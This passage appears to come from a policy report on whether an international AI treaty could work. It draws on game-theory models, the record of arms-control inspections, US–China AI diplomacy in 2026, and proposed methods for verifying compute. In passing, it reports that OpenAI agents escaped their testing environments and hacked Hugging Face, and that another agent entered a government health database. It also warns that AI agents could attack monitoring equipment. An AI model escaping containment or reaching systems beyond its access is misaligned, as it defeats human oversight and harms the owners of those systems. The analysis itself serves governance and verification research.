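- If one leaves, the other two would get 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2 by carrying on, so they stop complying. The state that left now gets nothing instead of 0.2, so it would rather stay.
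- A state outside gets 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 without paying anything. If it joined, it would get 4 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.6, so it stays out.

Raising *b* makes cooperation more valuable but shrinks the group that can sustain it. These figures are for a world of ten states, with a cost of 1 for each that complies:

| Benefit from each state that complies | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain if all ten complied | Total gain under the stable treaty |
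|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.22 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 30 | 9 |

Everyone joins only when there is hardly anything to gain. Barrett concludes that states are worst at sustaining cooperation where they need it most.

A large group might threaten to abandon the treaty if any member left, but nobody would believe the threat. With ten members and a benefit of 0.4, the nine who remained would each get 9 × 0.4 − 1 = 2.6 by continuing with the treaty and nothing by abandoning it. Barrett finds the same limit when states deal with each other repeatedly, as long as they can renegotiate after someone cheats. Even governments that always keep their promises can stay out, because no rule obliges them to promise anything. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer addressed this problem by restricting trade with countries that didn't join.

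The model treats all states as alike, but two countries account for most of the leading AI development. Suppose that when either the United States or China holds back, it gives up 1 and both countries gain 0.6, while restraint by any other state is worth almost nothing. If both comply, each gets a net gain of 0.2. If one leaves, the other would lose 0.4 by complying alone, so it stops too, and the state that left loses its 0.2. A treaty between the two can therefore hold, and it provides nearly all the benefit. But if either refuses, no group of other states can replace it. Weakening the terms to attract another hundred members would achieve very little, while a concession that brought in the United States or China could decide whether there is a treaty at all.

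Weakening every term of the treaty may not be that concession. A government that takes the danger less seriously might value each side's restraint at only 0.3. It would get 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 from the treaty and refuse. Halving every obligation might halve both the cost and the benefit, but the government would still lose 0.2. If dropping one very intrusive term instead cut the cost to 0.5 and the value of each side's restraint only to 0.28, the government would gain 0.06 and could sign.

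The model also assumes that every state can see who complies and has time to react. If one country could secretly train a decisive system before its rival noticed, the rival's threat to resume training would come too late to deter it. The threat would depend on inspection, so negotiators who leave inspection out to win consent may remove either side's reason to keep the agreement.

### Why good compliance can mean little

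Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, usually without anyone punishing them for lapses. Some scholars of international law inferred that punishment matters little and that officials should treat breaches as administrative problems to solve together. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that good compliance may only show how little the treaties required. They imagine a school board member who has cut music budgets. She hears as many mistakes at concerts in a better-funded district as in her own and decides that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

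A model of tariffs shows why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each would gain from a joint cut but would gain more by cheating on it. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. With the numbers Downs and colleagues chose, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

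Arms control partly supports these claims. The SALT II agreement of 1979 allowed the superpowers to increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%, roughly as they had already planned. Members of the Washington Naval Treaty, which required much more, also cheated much more. The United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons under a limit of 33,000, and one Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than Japan had announced. Under the old trade rules, a country could block a ruling against itself, and members used sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much larger cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made rulings and retaliation almost automatic.

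The INF Treaty and the strategic arms treaty of 1991 fit this argument poorly, because they required deep cuts and set no penalties. Downs and colleagues suggest that the cuts were less deep than they look, since the political system that had built up the Soviet arsenal no longer exists. That is more convincing for the 1991 treaty than for the INF Treaty, which was signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. A change in what a government wants can evidently replace some enforcement, though treaty designers cannot arrange such a change.

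By this standard, both governments could fully comply with the understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should stay involved in military decisions, and it could still achieve nothing. It would make a difference only if one of them would otherwise have left humans out.

### Chance of adoption times harm averted

The earlier comparison between a modest measure and a treaty extends to cases where asking for one affects the chances of the other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strong treaty has a 5% chance of adoption and would avert 80% of the expected harm, while a weak treaty has a 60% chance and would avert 5%. On average, the strong treaty would then avert 4% of the expected harm (0.05 × 0.8) and the weak one 3% (0.6 × 0.05).

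This calculation assumes that asking for the weak treaty rules out getting the strong one. Let *p* be the chance that governments adopt the strong treaty after advocates ask for the weak one. With probability *p* they avert 0.8 of the harm, and otherwise they avert 0.03 on average, so asking for the weak treaty averts an expected 0.8*p* + 0.03(1 − *p*) of the harm.

| Chance of a strong treaty after asking for the weak one | Value of asking for the weak treaty | Value of asking only for the strong treaty |
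|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| 1% | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| 5% | 0.069 | 0.040 |
| 10% | 0.107 | 0.040 |

Asking for the weak treaty and holding out for a strong one are worth the same when *p* is about 1.3%. If the weak treaty trains inspectors and raises the chance of a strong one from 5% to 10%, asking for the weak treaty is worth more than twice as much as holding out. If it satisfies the public and cuts the chance to 1%, holding out is slightly better.

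The table omits one advantage of the strong request, which is that governments that reject a strong treaty may still adopt a weak one, as they did in 1963. If the weak treaty still has a 60% chance after such a rejection, asking for the strong treaty is worth 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.03, or about 0.069. The weak request is worth the same if it leaves the chance of a strong treaty at 5%. The choice then depends entirely on how each request changes the odds of the other treaty.

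People will also disagree about how much harm each treaty averts. Scher and colleagues at MIRI, who think only a halt would be enough, would say the weak treaty averts almost none. Earlier treaties provide some evidence about how much weaker and stronger agreements change what states do.

### Studies of many treaties

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a review that they and their colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. In an interview for Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier said the team had searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine, and the final analysis covered 53 treaties.

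Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects that governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only design choice the team examined that seemed to help, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency did not. Some treaties may have done harm. The Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with increases in child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences when they ignore them. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that, outside trade and finance, future treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort.

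If this applies to AI, a scientific panel or an incident channel would probably change little, and an inspectorate that could only write reports might not do much better. But the review's findings may not apply to a deal between the United States and China, because it covered only treaties among more than two countries and so left out the arms agreements between Washington and Moscow. It did find larger effects when fewer countries negotiated, which is mildly encouraging for an agreement between two.

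The method also has limits. To combine very different outcomes, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is an estimated effect divided by its standard error. A large study therefore gets a higher score than a small one that finds the same effect. The score measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how much good it did. A treaty that slightly reduced the risk of nuclear war might save more lives than all the others without showing any effect in such data. Governments also choose which treaties to enforce, and they may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply.

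Research on a single treaty can deal with some of these problems. In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 statistical studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Six had linked the treaty to less nuclear proliferation, and seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship. According to an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the treaty's effect is hard to measure because countries that never wanted nuclear weapons lose little by joining, so members might have gone without them anyway.

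Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then matching members with non-members that were similar in this and other ways. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, they put the yearly chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons at 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it. If those chances stayed constant for ten years, about half the non-members would start a programme, compared with about one in nine members.

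The matching cannot account for ambitions that leaders hide. Still, Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden factors would have to be quite large to reverse the result, and CSIS considers theirs the most credible statistical answer so far. A companion article, CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, adds that no country has made nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. This is good evidence that a widely accepted treaty with inspectors can restrain states. But the treaty allowed the United States, the Soviet Union and China to keep their weapons, so its record is little evidence of whether a treaty would restrain the most powerful states.

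### Biological and chemical weapons

Two treaties on related weapons, one without inspectors and one with them, allow a rougher comparison. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The convention required little of the United States, because President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969.

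The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, hiding much of it in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

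From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and expose commercial and military secrets. More than fifty years after states signed the convention, it still has no inspectorate. It may have discouraged other governments from starting weapons programmes, but its history shows that a weak agreement can go decades without growing into a strong one, so *p* in the earlier sum can stay near zero for that long.

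The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The United States, Russia and China all joined, and inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. A member can also demand a “challenge inspection” of another, which Wasil says can start within 12 hours of notice. No member has used this right.

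The inspectorate has done less well against governments willing to break the rules. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over its declared stockpile, but later used chemical weapons again. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used them in Ukraine. Russia lost its place on the OPCW's governing council, but in late 2024 Wasil noted that the organisation had not officially investigated the allegations.

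Inspection probably explains only part of the difference between the two conventions. Chemical arsenals are bulky, and armies had begun to doubt their usefulness. The US Congress had told the army in 1985 to destroy most of the American stockpile, so the convention required less change from the United States than the tonnage suggests. Biological weapons work can fit into a few laboratories and looks much like medical research. In AI, large data centres are as hard to hide as chemical arsenals, while research on training methods is closer to work on pathogens.

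### The nuclear inspectors' record

The IAEA has been checking civil nuclear programmes for more than sixty years. Afina and Lewis do not want to copy it for AI, but in 2023 they judged that it had been extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s, where the agency missed a weapons programme, and in North Korea, where it found violations but could not reverse them.

Inspectors in Iraq checked only the places the government declared. They regularly visited buildings at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium elsewhere on the same site, and they learned of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger model agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples, though each country can decide whether to accept it. Unlike the biological weapons convention, the inspectorate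 became stronger after a failure. It already had staff and a governing board that could propose the change.

The agency was right about Iraq the next time. In March 2003 it reported finding no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded that month anyway, and later searches confirmed the inspectors' finding.

Inspectors detected North Korea's cheating early, but the country still built a nuclear bomb. In 1992 their samples indicated that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection the following year, then froze its reactor under a 1994 deal with the United States. It expelled the inspectors when that deal collapsed in 2002, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had fourteen years' warning, but they could not agree on terms or penalties that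 would stop the weapons program.

The deal that Iran concluded in 2015 with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany was much stricter. For fifteen years Iran was to hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and enrich it to no more than 3.67%, while weapons typically need about 90%. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, explains in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that the limits were meant to keep Iran about a year away from being able to build a weapon, which would give other governments time to respond if it tried.

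The inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board declared that Iran had breached its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions in September, and in October Iran declared that the deal had ended.

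As bombs were falling on Iran, Brundage wrote that almost nobody disputed the International Atomic Energy Agency's main findings, but that they had not prevented the attack. He thinks the Iran nuclear deal might have prevented the attack if the deal had survived. He still favours an AI counterpart, partly because chips should be easier to track than uranium. The world depends on one leading manufacturer of advanced chips, TSMC, and one maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, ASML.

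Brundage expects inspectors to have a "last mile" problem. They could probably monitor the ten largest data centres, but the largest hundred would be much harder, and they might not notice if a company disabled a safety feature that was slowing its research. An AI agreement might also give only months of warning, or conceivably hours, compared with the year that the Iran deal provided.

The Iran deal restrained Iran for as long as the United States kept its side. That supports inspection, but estimates of how much harm a strong AI treaty would avert should allow for a powerful state leaving after an election. Wasil thinks that expecting constant compliance is unrealistic and that an AI agreement should aim to give safety researchers more time. On this view, a treaty that held for ten years and then collapsed could still avert much of the harm if researchers made enough progress in those years.

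### Treaties made without the powerful states

Some governments have written strong treaties without waiting for the powerful states. In 1996, talks that included the major military powers produced only partial restrictions on anti-personnel landmines, and Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban. The United States joined the ban negotiations late and asked for an exception for its mines in Korea. The other governments refused to weaken the text, so the United States stayed out. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, but Russia, China and India did not.

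More than 160 states eventually joined the Mine Ban Treaty, which has no standing inspectorate, and they have destroyed over 55 million stored mines. The number of people recorded as killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. The treaty accounts for only part of this decline, since some wars ended and donors paid for clearance. It also seems to have influenced states outside it. The legal trade in antipersonnel mines almost stopped, and the United States has hardly used them since 1991.

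Russia's absence mattered more after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines there on a huge scale. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice of withdrawal, and by late February 2026 all five had left. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not allow a state to leave during a war. By 2024, recorded casualties had risen above 6,000 again.

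A government with little use for a weapon can keep a ban on it regardless of what outsiders do, but the ban is much harder to keep for a government that expects to fight a country outside the treaty. Most members of an AI treaty would face this difficulty from the start, because the systems they feared would mainly come from the two absent countries.

Members could try to penalize countries that stayed outside, as parties to the Montreal Protocol did. A coalition that included the Netherlands and Taiwan could in principle withhold ASML's chipmaking machines and TSMC's chips from countries that refused to join. But the Dutch and Taiwanese governments depend on American military protection, so they are unlikely to do this to the United States.

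The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has had less effect than the landmine ban so far. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, and more than seventy have since joined. Its text is sweeping, but nearly all its members had already promised under the NPT never to acquire nuclear weapons, so joining changed little for them. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined or dismantled weapons because of it, and China has more than doubled its arsenal since 2017. Supporters hope the treaty will gradually stigmatize nuclear weapons, as the landmine ban stigmatized landmines even in some countries that never signed it.

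## What the United States and China refuse on AI, and why

In 2026 the United States and China turned down different forms of AI oversight. The United States rejected any global authority over AI but agreed to discuss AI with China. China called for global rules and founded an organisation to promote cooperation, but did not publicly offer to let foreign inspectors into its AI laboratories. The two countries also reached several understandings, but none gives either a way to check on the other.

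### From the Beijing summit to the Washington summit

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). American and Chinese officials had last formally discussed AI risks in May 2024, and President Biden and Xi later agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The new agreement was vaguer. Bessent wanted the talks to stop powerful models from reaching non-state groups, but the Chinese announcement gave no agenda. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

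On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. The founders included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Guterres attended the ceremony, but no major Western democracy joined. China presented the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating it.

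The new organisation is a treaty-based intergovernmental body, but cooperation and sharing don't require inspectors, and its members may not want any. Pakistan, one of the founders, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures “must not become instruments of denial of technology”, as Roytburg reports. The MIRI draft would use chip export controls against countries that don't join it, which is close to what Pakistan objected to.

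Trump gave the American position at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, rejecting any attempt to build a “globalist scheme” to control AI. He said he would not stifle something that would be “bigger than the industrial revolution”, but added that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). His reasons were economic growth and American leadership, not the risk of exposing secrets to inspectors, which scholars often give as the main obstacle to arms control.

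The next day, France chaired the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Two months earlier, a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, nevertheless warned that international dialogue “cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance”. China's ambassador took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

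Kratsios had told the Security Council much the same a year earlier, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*. The incidents of the summer in between had not changed the American answer. The United States had also rejected weaker measures than a strong institution. In February 2025 it declined to sign the Paris AI summit's nonbinding closing statement, which China signed. An advocate who weakened a proposal to suit Washington would therefore have to change who runs it as well as what it requires.

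Talks between the two governments went better. On 24 September China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Bessent had met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York that week, and the American side had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Also on 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

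The two governments then announced the standing dialogue and the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both statements, which are almost identical, except that the White House wrote “super intelligence” where Beijing wrote “AI”. Both promised another exchange, the White House “by November” and Beijing in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

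### The November talks

The incident channel was still unfinished in November, when Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) paraphrased Bessent as saying that the two countries “are establishing” it. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Xi again asked the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks, and Trump listed “super intelligence” alongside farm products and energy as areas for cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). On the same visit, Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation but acknowledged that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global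 AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The following day, Bessent said in a television interview that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention such an agreement. Bessent first applied it to any military decision, and then only to “major military actions”. An officer who spent two seconds approving a list of targets chosen by AI might satisfy either version. The nuclear pledge of 2024 was narrower, but both governments had publicly confirmed it.

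It is unclear whether the dialogue held another session. In September, IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) suggested that the promised “next exchange” meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and Xinhua's account of that meeting mentions no separate session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have tariffs to settle.

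| What governments agreed in 2026 | Binding? | Who could verify it? | Does it create a body with authority over AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To hold talks (May) | No | Each side can see whether the other attends | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (July) | Yes, for members once it is in force | No inspectors announced | It creates a body, but with no announced power to inspect or restrict development |
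| Standing US–China dialogue (September) | No | Each side can see whether the other attends | No |
| Incident channel (September) | No | Nobody, unless spies or journalists learn of an incident that a government hid | No |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November) | No | Nobody | No |

This record supports the prediction of refusal most clearly for the United States and for institutions under the UN. It does not show how either government would respond to a deal in which each country limited its own developers and let the other's inspectors verify the limits, because neither publicly offered one in 2026. Trump's objection to a “globalist scheme” would not obviously apply to a bilateral deal that he had negotiated himself, but his objection to slowing the industry would still apply.

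### China's support for the UN

China's public position sounds much closer to what advocates of oversight want. When asked in September whether talks with Washington were enough to govern AI, its foreign ministry said the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that countries discuss “globally applicable rules and standards”, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

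A government can hold all these positions and still refuse every inspection. Rules and standards may leave each country to supervise its own companies, and China could veto any Security Council action against itself. As long as the United States rejects global governance outright, China gives up very little by supporting it and looks like the more responsible power.

China accepts foreign inspectors at its chemical plants and civil nuclear sites. But it has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal, and for decades it had far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia. China seems more willing to open sites where it has little to lose than those where openness would reveal a weakness. Inspections of its AI laboratories would probably reveal one, since the laboratories trail their American counterparts and depend partly on foreign chips.

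China's statements would mean more if its officials said which facilities they would register, or agreed to test inspection equipment at one of them. Either would be a small concession, and the dialogue would be a natural place to ask for it.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

American opinion is less settled than the president's speeches suggest. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain “precursor” traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' “Superintelligence” Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

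Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers approve it before the current Congress ends. Casar has already named a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) reported that in early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again demanded a ban.

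The bill is weak evidence that the United States will soon accept a treaty, because it has only two sponsors and Trump could veto anything that passed. But a proposal to halt the technology now has sponsors in both chambers, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. After a domestic ban, the US government would also have an urgent reason to find out whether Chinese companies were continuing, and it could offer American inspectors and records in exchange.

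### Why arms control is rare

A government that wanted a limit might still refuse the inspections. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They ask why rivals so rarely agree to limit arms, when an arms race costs both of them a great deal and often leaves the balance between them much as it was. Rivals should be able to agree on that balance and save the money.

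They argue that inspecting a state shows its rival whether it is complying, but also where its forces are, how strong they are and how to defeat them. A state will join an agreement only if inspections reveal enough about its rival to rule out serious cheating, but not so much about itself that it becomes easier to attack, and often no arrangement meets both conditions.

A treaty that both sides want can fail for this reason. Suppose a treaty is worth 3 to each government before counting the harm from exposed secrets, and neither will sign unless inspections would catch at least 80% of serious cheating.

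| Inspection arrangement | Chance of catching a cheat | Cost of exposed secrets | Treaty's value after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 30% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Visits to declared sites | 60% | 2 | 1 |
| Resident inspectors who can read all records | 90% | 5 | −2 |

The first two arrangements would miss too much cheating, and the drawbacks of the third would outweigh the treaty's benefits. Both governments would therefore refuse, even though neither wants to cheat.

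Several changes could lead the United States and China to accept the treaty. A better instrument might catch 85% of cheating at a loss of 2 to each side, leaving each with a net gain of 1. If both governments became more afraid of the race, the treaty might be worth 6 to them, enough for them to accept resident inspectors. Relations might also improve enough that exposed secrets mattered less. Asking for fewer inspections would not help, because the treaty would then catch less than the 80% of cheating that each side needs it to catch.

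Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the competition among the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of all arming by states worldwide in the past two centuries.

Iraq shows that a state's fear of inspections can be well founded. UN inspectors had authority to search for banned weapons almost anywhere, including sites belonging to the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, with targets that included the security forces. By then Iraq had destroyed most of what the inspectors were looking for, but it could not prove this without helping a government that wanted to overthrow Saddam.

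Early in the Cold War, the Soviet Union had few long-range missiles and bombers, and inspectors would have learned how few and where they were. Once American satellites were photographing Soviet bases anyway, an agreement that relied on satellites revealed little more. The superpowers could then limit missile silos and submarines, which they could count from space, years before the Soviet Union accepted inspectors on the ground.

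The theory is hard to use for prediction because nobody can measure how much security a state would lose through a given inspection. Almost any refusal or acceptance can be explained afterwards by saying that the loss was too large or had become smaller. The theory also explains only some refusals. A government may turn down a treaty because it expects to win the race, or because it doesn't believe in the danger. Trump's speeches fit those two reasons better, and improved inspection equipment would address neither.

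Even talks without inspections can raise the problem in a mild form. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials recommended the AI dialogue in July, partly because it would give the United States insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That aim would give Chinese officials a reason to say little.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They ask how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart, and how deeply the technology is built into a country's economy and armed forces. If the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is also widespread, a close inspection exposes much more than what they came to check. AI has both problems. The same chips can serve a bank, train a new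 model or analyse drone footage, and all three jobs may run in one building.

### What inspectors would see

An inspector enforcing the MIRI draft would need several kinds of information, and some are much more sensitive than others.

| What inspectors would check | What they would learn from it | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Number, type and location of chips | The largest training run a country could attempt | Its total computing power, any smuggled chips, and targets for sabotage |
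| Power use | Whether a site is running, and roughly how hard | The timing and size of projects |
| Training records, including code and data | Whether a run was the one its developer declared | Training methods and confidential or classified data |
| Model weights | Whether the finished model matches the records, and what it can do | The entire model, which a thief could copy and run |

A chip count would disadvantage China more than the United States. Washington would learn from it how well American export controls are working, including how many restricted chips have reached China and how good China's own are. Bessent said in November that Chinese chips were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne. Accurate figures would let the United States correct that estimate and tighten the controls where restricted chips were getting through. If China joined a treaty that required a full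 register while the controls stayed in place, it would therefore be helping to enforce them.

Power use reveals less, and other countries can estimate some of it from outside. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so a cluster of 100,000 needs about 140 megawatts, as much as roughly 100,000 American homes. Satellite images can show the substations and cooling plant at a site that size. The sixteen chips that the MIRI draft would leave undeclared need about 22 kilowatts, about as much as ten electric kettles, and could not be found by satellite.

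Koonin objects that AI training looks like weather forecasting from outside. The more sensitive checks answer this objection, because inspectors can tell the two apart by reading the records of what the chips computed. But those records can also reveal training methods, which are the main thing a leading company knows and its rivals don't. Model weights are even more sensitive. A model with 700 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 700 gigabytes, so someone could walk out with the result of the whole training run on a portable drive.

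*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes ten ways to detect violations. States could use five of them without the other side's permission, including satellite images, whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence. Three others need access to data centres, chip factories or AI developers, and the last two depend on features in the chips themselves. The methods that need no permission avoid most of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because the other side is probably using them already. They would probably detect an undeclared data centre with 100,000 chips but miss a forbidden run in a declared one.

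### Methods that claim to reveal less

Engineers have tried to design inspections that reveal only whether a rule was broken. The idea comes from nuclear arms control. A machine can measure the radiation from a warhead inside a closed container, compare it with what a real warhead emits, and light a green or red lamp. The inspector never sees the measurements, which could reveal how the weapon works. American and Russian scientists built such devices in the 1990s, but no treaty has used them.

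Yonadav Shavit set out a version for AI in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Later proposals build on the same steps:

1. The developer keeps a complete record of a training run and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of it. The fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from the files. It changes if anyone alters the record, but nobody can work out the record from it.
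2. While the run is going on, the chips or a device attached to them save occasional samples of what they are computing. The samples stay in the building.
3. Inspectors later choose some stretches of the run at random. A secure computer on the site repeats those stretches from the developer's record and compares the results with the samples.
4. The computer reports only whether they match.

Inspectors need to repeat very little of the work. If a developer falsified 5% of the record and inspectors checked 60 random stretches, they would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one false stretch. If only 1% were false, 60 checks would give them a 45% chance, and they would need about 300 checks to reach 95%.

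These sums depend on every check working and on the inspectors knowing about all the chips, and neither is certain. Two honest runs on the same chips can differ slightly because of how the hardware rounds numbers, so the computer has to tolerate small mismatches, and a clever cheat might hide something within that tolerance. Chips in an undeclared building would produce no samples.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through programmes for whistleblowers. A country that defeated one layer would still have to get past the others. But the researchers concede that engineers have yet to build or properly test some of this technology, and they think confident verification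 needs significant further research.

Attached devices have a practical advantage over new chips because they could monitor the millions of AI chips that companies already own. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues for building more into the hardware, by putting a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a casing that responds to tampering. The processor would check whether the chip's work followed the agreed rules and could block work that didn't.

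All these methods require each side to trust the equipment instead of the inspectors. Chinese officials would suspect that an American-made computer was copying weights, and American officials would suspect that a Chinese-made one always reported a match. The two sides could publish the design, build the devices together, and let each side pick some at random to take apart. For this, engineers from both countries would have to work together for a long time before any treaty took effect, and for now the two governments have agreed only to exchange views.

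The equipment would also have to withstand attacks by the AI systems it was monitoring. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July had first escaped environments meant to contain them. A state that wanted to cheat could use similar agents to attack the monitoring devices, and treaty designers should probably assume that it would. For that reason, in-person inspectors and employees willing to report violations would still be useful, even though both expose more than a device that gives one answer.

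### AI compared with missiles

AI is harder to control than missiles in some ways. Unlike a missile, it has many purposes. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could watch a missile being cut up, but nobody can prove that they have deleted the last copy of a model. The banned missiles also stayed the same from year to year, whereas a given amount of computation produces a more capable model every year. Private companies own most of the relevant machines, so inspections would threaten commercial secrets as well as military ones. Finally, a country that cheated with missiles needed many of them to change the balance of power, but one successful training run might be enough.

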